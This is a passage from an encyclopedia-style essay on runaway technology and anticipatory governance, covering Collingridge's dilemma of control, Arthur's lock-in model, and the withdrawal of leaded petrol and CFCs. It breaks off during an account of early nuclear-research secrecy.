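# Runaway technology and anticipatory governance

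## What a runaway technology is, and what governing it early means

A runaway technology is one that keeps developing or spreading even though the people responsible for governing it want to redirect or stop it, either because nobody can or because doing so would require sacrifices that nobody will make. Technologies can be runaway to different degrees. Governments have eliminated some products that once looked permanent, and they have lived for decades with others that many of them say they would rather not have.

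Anticipatory governance is a society's capacity to manage an emerging technology while it can still be managed. Its methods are studying possible futures, involving the public, and bringing social and ethical inquiry into the research itself. Governing a technology early is difficult because it is easiest to change when people know least about what it will do.

### Senses of "runaway"

In its narrowest use, the word describes machines whose cognitive abilities may eventually overtake those of humans. The philosopher Nayef Al-Rodhan (2022) uses it this way in *Transdisciplinarity, neuro-techno-philosophy, and the future of philosophy*. This use rests on an argument the mathematician Irving J. Good made in the 1960s. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and human intelligence "would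 be left far behind".

This sense is too narrow for comparing technologies. A technology's intelligence may well affect how governable it is, but the two are separate. A petrol additive has no cognition and can still be very hard to get off the market, while a highly capable machine might stay under effective political control.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a much larger claim. He used the term *la technique* for the totality of rational, efficient methods in every field of human activity, including methods of organisation as well as machines, and held that this totality had become autonomous and now obeyed its own laws. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) took up the idea and used "autonomous technology" as a general label for every view on which technology has escaped human direction. The word "autonomous" comes from moral philosophy, where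 it describes a will that gives laws to itself. It is a very odd word to apply to tools, since one would expect tools to follow human will. Ellul accepted the consequence for people, writing that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy."

Winner called the notion "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and asked why so many sober people, including the physicist Werner Heisenberg and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, had voiced it. He answered that experience had undermined the ordinary beliefs that people understand and control what they make, and that tools are neutral between purposes. Each specialist understands only a small part of the technology that everyone depends on. Weapons systems and road networks seem to grow by a momentum of their own, and large technical systems favour some purposes and crowd out others.

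Part of that momentum has an ordinary explanation, which Winner discusses as the "technological imperative". A device works only if its surroundings supply what it needs. Cars need factories, repair shops, fuel and highways, so a society that has chosen cars must choose those things too, or the original choice was pointless. Once people rely on electricity for the basic activities of life, building enough power stations seems a necessity rather than a policy, and anyone who questions it sounds mad. The momentum comes from a long series of reasonable steps, each of which makes the next one harder to refuse.

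Ellul's thesis is about technology as a whole, which makes it nearly impossible to check. The broad sense of "runaway" from the start of this section applies to particular technologies, so it can be checked case by case. A technology counts as runaway in this sense only if someone responsible for governing it wants a change, but its development or spread continues because they cannot make that change or would have to sacrifice too much to do so. This excludes technologies that spread quickly because nearly everyone is content with them. It also excludes those that a government could halt tomorrow with little sacrifice but prefers to keep, even if keeping them is bad policy.

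### The dilemma of control

The standard account of why technologies are hard to steer comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early on, people could control a technology but cannot know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

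In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson explains that a technology's effects are hard to know early on because the technology is still changing. Many of the effects appear only when firms build products and sell them in large numbers, and people and institutions change their behaviour around them. The same process makes the technology harder to control later, because those firms and users now have an interest in its continuing. Its defenders also tend to organise sooner than its victims, because the benefits are usually concrete, quick and easy for particular people to capture, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread thinly over everyone.

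More knowledge does not always help, either. Parson cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries and other natural resources, where nobody is sure how much exploitation is sustainable. Political pressure pushes officials to resolve the uncertainty optimistically, in favour of a bigger catch, so the people who would profit from an overestimate have some influence over what counts as known.

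Besides describing the dilemma, Collingridge developed terms for how bad a mistake about technology would be. The *control cost* of a decision is the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. *Corrigibility* is how easily people can discover and correct a mistaken decision. He also valued choices that are *insensitive to error*, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and that making it costs little more than choosing correctly from the start.

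Suppose a power company expects to need a thousand megawatts of new capacity in ten years. It can order one very large station now, or it can add small plants as demand appears. If the forecast is right, the large station may well produce cheaper electricity. But if the company learns in the fourth year that the forecast was double the real need, the large station leaves it with a half-built plant that it has spent heavily on and can neither use nor shrink. With the small plants, it can stop ordering. The second plan has a lower control cost, and the company could have known that on the first day without knowing anything about future demand. Collingridge therefore advises choosing the option with low fixed costs when the control cost itself is unknown, because less money is lost if the choice turns out to be wrong.

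Collingridge thought real energy planners tended to do the opposite, and he called the trap they were in the *hedging circle*. They forecast demand generously because they think a shortage would be the more expensive mistake. They build large central power stations to meet the forecast. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more energy, so demand rises towards the forecast. The forecast then looks accurate, and the planners make another generous one.

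The circle is hard to leave because all the evidence available within it supports the planners' choices. Nobody observes how much energy people would have used if the stations had not been built. Smaller, decentralised supply and investment in efficiency always look riskier, because the planners measure risk as the chance of falling short of a demand that their own building programme helps to create. Competent forecasters can therefore make predictions that come true and still be wrong about what the society needed.

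Collingridge meant the dilemma as a reason to choose technologies of a particular kind, though people often cite it as proof that technology is uncontrollable. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument, which is mostly about remedies. Collingridge took from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that error is unavoidable and that the sensible response is to get good at finding it. He took from the political scientist Charles Lindblom a preference for small steps that the affected groups can contest. He concluded that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take incrementally, and should keep several technical options open so that they don't depend on any one.

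He also offered warning signs that do not require knowing the future: long lead times, large unit size, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

The advice has limits. Small units give up economies of scale, which is a real loss when the forecast turns out to be right. Genus and Stirling also grant that a problem such as climate change seems to call for fast, sweeping change, which conflicts with taking small steps. The warning signs identify only one kind of inflexibility. A flask of organisms able to multiply in the wild would be small and cheap and need no infrastructure, but it might be impossible to recall them once released.

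### Knowledge, power and five conditions

The dilemma is false as a universal law. Parson points out that industrial democracies have cut much of their older pollution and that flying has grown safer for decades, which would not have happened if people could never act in time. But he keeps the dilemma's central tension and splits it into two requirements. *Knowledge conditions* are met when people know enough about a risk, its causes and the likely effects of intervening to choose a response. *Control conditions* are met when they can carry out that response, which takes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support.

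The split is useful because one can fail without the other. An entirely new engine may produce exhaust whose chemistry is already familiar, so regulators know from the start what to do about it. In other cases, the danger may be well understood but nobody can act on it.

Five conditions recur in the histories of technologies that people have found hard to steer:

- *Entrenchment*: investments, habits and interests grow up around a technology until changing it becomes very costly.
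- *Rivalry*: each developer continues because it fears that the others will continue whatever it does.
- *Diffusion*: the ability to make or use the technology spreads to more and smaller actors.
- *Self-propagation*: the technology spreads without further human action, as a gene can when it copies itself through a wild population.
- *Self-acceleration*: the technology contributes to the speed of its own further development.

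Most of these make a technology harder to control more than they make it harder to understand. Rivals may agree completely about a danger and still keep competing, and a regulator may understand a technique but struggle to control it if thousands of small laboratories can use it. Self-acceleration does both, because it leaves less time to learn about the technology and less time to respond.

Collingridge wrote about both entrenchment and competition. In competition, he worried less about the fear of falling behind than about how it narrows choice, because when firms or states all race to perfect the same design, nobody explores the alternatives.

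### Anticipatory governance

Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma of control was to keep technologies changeable for longer. Anticipatory governance instead tries to help people understand a technology better while it is still easy to change. Scholars of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, developed the idea. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014) defines it as a broad capacity, extended through society, to act on many kinds of input and manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible".

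"Governance" here means more than government. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, complains that debate swings between "doing" and "banning". He illustrates the attitude behind "doing" with the slogan of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair: "Science finds, genius invents, industry applies, man adapts." The other side calls for moratoria, or temporary halts to research or use. Licences, liability rules, patents, technical standards, treaties, codes of conduct and public protest fall between the two, and Guston also counts the laboratory as a place where governance happens.

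The capacity has three parts, which Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008), in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, name in their subtitle: foresight, engagement and integration.

Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform present decisions. For example, Guston's centre at Arizona State University held a scenario workshop with a laboratory developing a table-top device to detect disease from small samples of blood, urine or saliva before symptoms appear. Engagement is a two-way exchange of information between researchers and the public. In 2008 the centre ran a citizens' forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement at six places across the United States. Integration brings social scientists and humanities scholars into close collaboration with scientists and engineers, often inside the laboratory, so that they can discuss purposes and consequences during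 the work instead of waiting for an ethics review of the finished product, when it is too late to do so.

Barben and colleagues, as Guston reports, hold that nobody can build foresight, engagement and integration separately. Foresight gives the public worked-out futures to discuss, and scientists learn what the public values through engagement. Writing a believable scenario takes the same close work between natural and social scientists that integration requires. On this view, a consultation with nothing concrete to discuss, or a set of scenarios that no engineer reads, would have little value.

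These scholars insist on the difference between anticipation and prediction. Guston traces "anticipation" to the Latin *ante* (beforehand) and *capere* (to take into possession), and links it to "capacity". A hospital that rehearses for a train crash becomes able to cope with one, and probably with several similar emergencies, without predicting that a crash will happen. Similarly, anticipation gives people several plausible futures to debate, whereas a prediction would give them a single future to pursue.

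A better reason for the distinction than etymology is that forecasts have a poor record when they matter most. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, quotes Pierre Wack, a former scenario planner at the oil company Shell: "Forecasts fail you just when you would need them most." Wack observed that forecasts are usually right, so people come to trust them, and then a major shift makes whole strategies obsolete.

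A second reason is that the future of a technology depends partly on what people decide. Nelson, Selin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Amplifying the Call for Anticipatory Governance* that institutions and choices determine whether a technology ends up cheap or exclusive, military or civilian, in public or private hands. Nobody can know what researchers will be able to do, but what they and their funders are trying to do, and what they neglect, is "quite knowable", and one can work out likely conflicts from it. This seems the strongest form of the case for anticipation, because it relies on studying existing budgets, laws and motives rather than predicting discoveries. It is weaker where a discovery would be about as dangerous no matter who controlled it.

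Using scenarios instead of predictions makes the work harder to evaluate, because a forecast can turn out wrong, but it is less clear what would show that a scenario was bad. Scenarios are usually judged by whether they are plausible, which is different from whether they are probable, and someone has to decide what counts as plausible. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes a project that developed plausible visions of nanotechnology, drew out the public's preferences among them and used those preferences to refine the visions. *Responsibility through Anticipation* (Urueña, 2022) goes further, arguing that much of the value of the exercise lies in having a wide range of people scrutinise which futures are plausible and which are desirable. This is a reasonable defence of scenario work as a discipline for thinking, but it does not show that the thinking changes any technology.

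The legal scholar Deirdre Ahern (2025) describes anticipatory governance as timely but not hasty. Foresight does not require immediate regulation. At first, anticipatory governance may only shift money and expertise towards a field that regulators will need to understand later.

Critics have objected more strongly on other points. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* addresses three of these objections, that nanotechnology is too indistinct to govern, that the public knows almost nothing about it, and that scholars who work so closely with scientists become complicit in their hubris. Guston concludes that anticipatory governance may not be a complete solution, but that it can help steer technology towards humane ends.

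Anticipatory governance has a further weakness when judged against Parson's two requirements. Its three capacities, foresight, engagement and integration, all improve what people know, including about each other's values, but none gives anybody the authority to stop anything. Genus and Stirling report a similar complaint about the wider movement for responsible innovation, that public engagement has often stayed at the margins while others made the key commitments elsewhere, sometimes at an even earlier stage. Anticipatory governance should therefore work best where ignorance is the main obstacle and an authority is willing to act. Where the obstacle is rivalry or diffusion, better foresight may help people understand the process without enabling anyone to halt it.

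### Whether "runaway" is an excuse

Some writers object to calling a technology runaway. They argue that the term presents human decisions as fate, which suits the people who made them. Winner himself gives the example of Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments. Speer told the Nuremberg court that there was "nothing to stop unleashed technology and science" from completing the destruction of mankind, and in his memoirs he used technology as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes. Winner rejects the excuse, but he finds it telling that Speer's readers accepted it so willingly.

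The economist Seymour Melman made the objection in general terms when he wrote about American military spending: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." He thought it was self-defeating to talk of people in the grip of their weapons, because it drew attention away from the officials at the top and how they kept control. Anyone who wanted to change the policy would have to start with those officials.

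Winner concedes that such criticisms make good sense, but replies that a process can consist entirely of choices and still be beyond the control of any one chooser. Every action enters a web of connections and has effects that nobody intended. Some of these effects are unforeseeable, but people could have anticipated many of them. Winner says they could have foreseen the rising noise of cities, for example, and limited it before it became a danger to health. They did not, because plans for innovation seldom included anything to prevent side effects. Winner calls unintended consequences "not not intended". Societies expect a new technology to do more than its designers had in mind, and they call the welcome surprises progress and put up with the rest. He calls the resulting drift a "voluntary determinism", which lasts as long as people avoid asking about outcomes too early.

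Rivalry shows more clearly than drift how a technology can run away even when every step is someone's deliberate decision. Two states may both prefer a world in which neither has a certain weapon, yet each builds it for fear that the other will. Neither could have brought about the world it preferred by deciding differently on its own.

This answers the charge of fatalism without excusing everyone. Speer ran a ministry and gave orders, and a man in his position cannot claim that nobody was responsible for what happened. The word "runaway" fits only where stopping would have required many people to act together and they had no workable way to do it. Even then, Melman's question about who decides is the right place to start, because any agreement to stop would have to bind the people who decide.

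## Leaded petrol and CFCs: entrenched products that were withdrawn

Governments got rid of leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, even though both were deeply entrenched. Thomas Midgley, an American engineer at General Motors, helped invent both within seven years. Rich countries stopped making CFCs about twenty years after the first warning. Leaded petrol stayed in use on American roads for about seventy years after scientists first objected to it, and the last country stopped selling it only in 2021.

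### How a lead turns into lock-in

The standard model of entrenchment comes from economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, people choose between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. A technology may improve because its manufacturers gain experience or because it becomes more useful as others use it. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which benefits more from a track gauge when more of its connecting lines use the same one.

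This example of the model uses invented numbers. Let *a* be the number of people already using technology A and *b* the number using B. Half the population has a taste for A and half for B, and each newcomer chooses whichever is worth more to them at that moment.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with a taste for A | 10 + *a* | 7 + *b* |
| Newcomer with a taste for B | 7 + *a* | 10 + *b* |

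At first everyone picks their favourite. But a newcomer who prefers B will choose A once 7 + *a* exceeds 10 + *b*, which happens when A leads by more than 3 users. From then on every newcomer chooses A and lengthens its lead, which is called lock-in. If each newcomer is equally likely to prefer A or B, chance determines which technology gets four users ahead first, and on average this takes only sixteen arrivals.

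Undoing the result gets harder with every new user. When A leads by 50, it is worth *b* + 57 to someone with a taste for B, while B is worth *b* + 10. B would have to improve by more than 47 to win back even the people who like it best. At a lead of 4, an improvement of just over 1 would have been enough. The improvement B needs, which is Collingridge's control cost in this example, therefore rises one for one with A's lead.

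A government that tries to reverse the lead with subsidies must pay more. When A leads by 50, people who prefer A want more than 53 to choose B. If the government can't tell who prefers which, it must offer that much to the next newcomer, slightly less to the one after, and so on until B is three ahead. The payments total about 1,431, compared with about 28 if it starts at a lead of 4.

The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose each user adds 2 to the value of B but still only 1 to the value of A. If the first four people all happen to prefer A, a one-in-sixteen chance, the fifth will choose A whatever their taste, and so will everyone after them. After a hundred users, A is worth at most 110 to the next person. Each of the hundred chose sensibly, but if they had all chosen B, it would be worth at least 207. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983)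 had already used an earlier version of the model to argue that rational individual choices can add up to an inefficient result, which ordinary policy measures cannot always shift.

Economists dispute how often this happens. In 1990 the best-known critics, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, re-examined the favourite example, the QWERTY keyboard, which had supposedly locked out a faster layout designed by August Dvorak. They found that much of the evidence for Dvorak's layout came from trials he was involved in, and that a US government test in 1956 had shown no advantage worth the retraining. They also argued that markets can avoid lock-in. If B will eventually be worth twice as much as A, its owner can profit by giving it away to early users and charging later ones. People should therefore rarely miss a better option that they know about and could have at a reasonable cost.

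Firms do think this way. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, on the company's programming language: "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas." But Arthur found in the 1989 paper that foresight can also strengthen lock-in, because people may adopt a technology sooner when they rationally expect others to choose it.

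Liebowitz and Margolis seem right that the famous examples were weaker than people supposed. But their remedy does little about products that harm bystanders, because it depends on an owner who gains by offering buyers a better deal, and someone breathing exhaust fumes is not a buyer. The table above leaves out this harm, so a market could be perfectly efficient by its users' standards and still poison people nearby.

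Another limitation of the model is that its users never leave, which makes its conclusions too pessimistic. Real cars and refrigerators wear out, so a government that can steer what newcomers buy may not have to win back existing users at all.

### Leaded petrol

Midgley was looking for a cure for engine knock, the rattle that occurs when part of the fuel in a cylinder explodes before the flame reaches it. Knock limited how tightly an engine could compress its fuel, and therefore how much power it could produce. In December 1921 Midgley's team found that less than a teaspoonful of tetraethyl lead per gallon stopped it. The team's own tests had shown that alcohol worked too, but refiners would have needed far more of it. Nobody could patent alcohol as a fuel, whereas General Motors could patent the lead additive. The main rival to lead therefore had no owner to sponsor it, and Liebowitz and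 Margolis's way out requires such an owner.

Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in February 1923. The following year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to market the lead additive. In October 1924 five workers died at Standard Oil's plant in New Jersey, some of them after violent delirium, and more than thirty others fell ill. Workers at plants in Ohio and at the chemical company DuPont also died. Several cities and states banned the fuel. Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and Hugh Cumming, the US Surgeon General, called a conference in Washington for 20 May.

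Stopping would have been easiest at this point, because the fuel had been on sale for little more than two years, it was already off the market, and almost no engine depended on it.

The people at the conference knew a good deal about the danger of lead. Physicians had recognised it as a poison since antiquity and knew that it accumulates in the body. In 1922 a chemist at the Public Health Service had warned that lead from exhausts might be a serious menace to public health. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial poisons, opposed the fuel at the conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had given a fair description of entrenchment a few weeks earlier, sixty-four years before Arthur's paper. He predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol, in cars that could run on nothing else, before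 the public noticed.

Nobody knew what small doses over many years would do to the general population, particularly to children. The deaths showed only that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill the people who made it, and the companies could answer, correctly, that better-sealed equipment would protect workers. Kettering, who was Midgley's superior at General Motors, and the other industry speakers said that the additive was essential to the progress of the car and had no practical substitute.

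Cumming had no legal power to ban the product, so he appointed a committee of experts. The committee had about seven months to compare about 250 drivers and garage workers in Ohio, some exposed to leaded petrol and some not. In January 1926 it reported that it saw no good grounds for a prohibition, provided that the industry followed safety rules. It also warned that longer experience might reveal slower, less obvious disease, and urged the government to fund further studies. Sales resumed that year, but no publicly funded studies followed.

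The 1925 conference had a specific, plausible suspicion about a familiar poison, and the product was already off the shelves. The companies won because proof of harm was lacking and everyone ended up treating its absence as permission to sell. Under the opposite rule, the same evidence would have kept the fuel off the market until somebody had tested it properly. If the suspicion had turned out to be wrong, the delay would have meant some years of weaker engines or more expensive fuel.

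The industry paid for most of the research that might have proved leaded petrol harmful. Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati, became Ethyl's medical adviser and ran a laboratory financed by Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. For about four decades he was the dominant authority on lead in the human body. He held that people had always absorbed lead from food and soil, that the body excreted it about as fast as it came in, and that it did no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. He said that anyone who disagreed should produce the data. American health officials now flag a child for follow-up at 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

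Much of Kehoe's measuring was careful. He fed lead to volunteers and had them breathe it for long periods, and he recorded what they excreted. When he found lead in nearly everybody, including villagers in Mexico who lived far from traffic, he concluded that it was natural. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so he had no uncontaminated group for comparison.

Kehoe had shown that the lead levels found in typical Americans were common, and concluded that they were normal and safe. In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth from lead isotopes, showed that this was a mistake. He had spent years trying to keep stray lead out of his samples and had found it everywhere. He estimated how much lead would reach people from rocks and soil alone, and calculated that typical Americans carried about a hundred times that natural amount.

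One might call this the Kehoe problem. The company that profits from a product pays for nearly all the research on its safety, and the rules let it keep selling the product until someone else proves harm. The problem can arise without fraud, simply because nobody with money has a reason to look for the missing comparison.

A new product that does harm in a familiar way should be one of the easier cases for regulators. Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that even then, advocates of control often lose the first round or two, but their chances improve over time because the harm grows with use and controls get cheaper. Leaded petrol fits this pattern, although the first round lasted almost fifty years. Regulators' existing knowledge of a poison helps them only if someone independent is measuring it.

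The move away from leaded petrol in the United States began with efforts to control other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required cuts of about 90 per cent in carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel from new cars. Carmakers could meet this requirement with the catalytic converter, a chamber in the exhaust system in which metals such as platinum turn these gases into carbon dioxide and water. Leaded petrol ruins the converter because lead coats the metals. General Motors had sold its share in Ethyl in 1962, and by 1970 its president was asking oil companies to remove lead from petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required larger filling stations to stock unleaded petrol from July 1974, and most new American cars had converters from the 1975 model year.

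In terms of Arthur's model, the converter made leaded petrol's market share irrelevant to new adopters. A new car could not use leaded petrol, however many other cars did, and each new car sold gave filling stations another reason to stock unleaded. Old cars went on burning leaded petrol until they were scrapped.

In 1973 the EPA also ordered refiners to reduce lead to protect people's health, and Ethyl sued. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 1976, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving harm. This overturned the rule Kehoe had long relied on. Average blood lead in the United States fell from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre between the late 1970s and about 1990. The government banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

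More than a hundred countries still sold leaded petrol in 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign against it. Their governments worried about the cost of converting refineries and about valve wear in older engines. Innospec, the last big maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burned leaded fuel after that.

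### CFCs

CFCs were developed to make refrigerators safer. Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could leak and poison people in their homes. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues produced a substitute that was neither flammable nor poisonous. By the early 1970s manufacturers were also using CFCs to propel sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards.

The same inertness meant that nothing in the lower atmosphere broke the gases down. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what would happen to them. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from much of that light:

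Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of this cycle unchanged and can repeat it, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland argued from laboratory chemistry, without any observed loss of ozone.

Early action against CFCs targeted spray cans, which accounted for more than half of American use. Hydrocarbon gases or a simple pump could replace the CFCs in them cheaply. Many shoppers stopped buying sprays, the manufacturer S. C. Johnson dropped CFCs in 1975, and a federal ban on most uses in sprays took effect in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway also acted early. But these measures left more entrenched uses alone. CFC use in refrigeration, foam and cleaning kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was again close to its earlier peak. DuPont, the largest producer, had wound down its search for substitutes around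 1980, when stricter rules began to look unlikely.

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by roughly 40 per cent since the 1970s. No model had predicted this ozone hole, because the models left out reactions that happen on cloud particles. A ring of winds around Antarctica traps very cold air, clouds form in it, and reactions on the cloud particles enable chlorine and bromine to destroy ozone, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere. The 1974 warning was right about which chemicals would destroy ozone, but not about where or how fast they would do so.

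Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later said the hole had played little part in the talks. That may be true of the bargaining itself, but the hole probably affected ministers at home.

The original treaty required industrial countries only to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Its most useful feature was a procedure for changing its own schedule. Scientific and technical panels report regularly to the member states, which can then tighten the limits on any substance already on the list. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority suffices, and the new limits bind everyone without another round of ratification. Adding a new substance takes a formal amendment. The members voted in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992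 they moved the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. The treaty was what Collingridge calls corrigible, because its members could easily correct a first target that proved too weak.

Other provisions encouraged reluctant countries to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to join risked losing its supply and its markets. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. Every country eventually ratified. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that members agreed in November 2026 on a US$695 million budget for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million in unspent money carried over.

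The structure of the industry also made CFCs easier to withdraw. Fewer than two dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. CFCs brought in only around 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and it had the chemists to develop replacements that it could patent and sell at higher prices. DuPont publicly backed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

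Ready substitutes only partly explain the treaty's success. They existed for sprays, but in refrigeration and electronics the pressure to regulate largely came first. DuPont resumed serious research when regulation looked likely again. Electronics firms had called CFC solvents indispensable, but soon found that they could clean many circuit boards with water, or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. This supports Parson's observation that long arguments over whether controls are feasible tend to lead to the inventions that make them feasible. An industry's claim that it has no alternative is therefore weak evidence while it has no reason to look for one.

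The treaty also limited CFC production without banning existing equipment, so owners could keep their refrigerators until they wore out. As with the catalytic converter, regulators targeted new purchases and let the stock of older equipment shrink on its own.

Manufacturers first replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then with HFCs, which do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. The members added HFCs to the treaty in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to estimates cited in the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

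The ozone layer is recovering slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. With current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the official 2022 assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

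The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 figure to unusual winds and still expects recovery later this century. The treaty's effect is clearer from a comparison by NOAA scientists, who found that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much ozone-destroying gas as it did in 2000.

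The treaty's remaining weak points are its exemptions and its monitoring. It does not restrict CFCs and similar substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years. In 2018 atmospheric scientists discovered that someone was producing a banned CFC again, and traced much of it to eastern China, where emissions then fell. That correction depended on having instruments in the right places, but when the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations in November 2026, they could not agree on the terms.

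### Why one took so much longer

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' public warning | 1925 | 1974 |
| First lasting US federal restriction | 1974 (49 years) | 1978 (4 years) |
| End of US road sales, or of CFC production in rich countries | 1996 (71 years) | 1996 (22 years) |
| End worldwide, small exemptions aside | 2021 (96 years) | 2010 (36 years) |

The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast because it counts the years for lead from a well-founded suspicion. Strong evidence that ordinary exposure was dangerous came much later, with Patterson's work in 1965 and Herbert Needleman's 1979 study, which linked lead in children's teeth to lower intelligence scores. Counting from 1965, the United States took 31 years to withdraw leaded petrol. Most of the difference therefore comes from the four decades when hardly anyone without ties to the industry was studying the question.

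No one controlled research on CFCs as Kehoe had controlled research on lead. Manufacturers funded studies and disputed the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, but universities and public agencies such as NASA were also studying the stratosphere, so no company could decide which measurements were made. Scientists also had ozone records from before the damage, which gave them the baseline that Kehoe's studies lacked.

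What producers stood to lose mattered more than how many of them there were. DuPont could sell the replacement for CFCs, while Ethyl had built its business on tetraethyl lead, and the better replacements for that were changes in refining that earned Ethyl nothing. The number of producers explains less, since even fewer companies made tetraethyl lead than made CFCs. A regulator has fewer firms to deal with when there are few producers, but those firms can also finance and steer the science more easily.

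CFCs were phased out sooner than leaded petrol, even though no country could save the ozone layer alone. Any country could have protected its own children from lead without waiting for the others, but governments often didn't. The need to act together on CFCs produced a treaty with deadlines, trade penalties and money for poorer countries. Nothing comparable existed for petrol until UNEP's voluntary campaign.

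Parson cautions that letting harm outpace control counts as success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving". The damage to the ozone layer has so far proved reversible, although the layer will take most of a century to heal. Blood lead levels fell within a few years of the phase-out of leaded petrol, but the damage to people who had grown up breathing lead was largely permanent.

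## Nuclear weapons: development driven by rivalry

A country that alone had nuclear weapons could threaten everyone else, whereas a country that went on making CFCs after its neighbours had stopped gained little over them. American scientists started work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first, and they finished it two months after Germany had surrendered. By 1950 the United States was developing a far more powerful weapon because it feared the Soviet Union, although both governments had told the United Nations that they wanted nuclear weapons abolished.

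### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, each could strike another nucleus, and the energy released would multiply very fast. By 1935 he was urging colleagues to share dangerous results only among physicists in a few countries, as Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). His colleagues disliked secrecy on principle and thought the chain reaction was unworkable, as it was in the form he then had in mind.

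In January 1939 news reached New York that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. By March Szilard and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, had found that the split released more neutrons, which meant a chain reaction was possible if it released enough of them. Fermi had answered Szilard's first request for secrecy with "Nuts!", but when others outvoted him he agreed to hold back the Columbia papers. Szilard and his friends then persuaded leading physicists in Britain and the United States to support a wider plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them and the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting America, agreed to go along with the plan despite his doubts.

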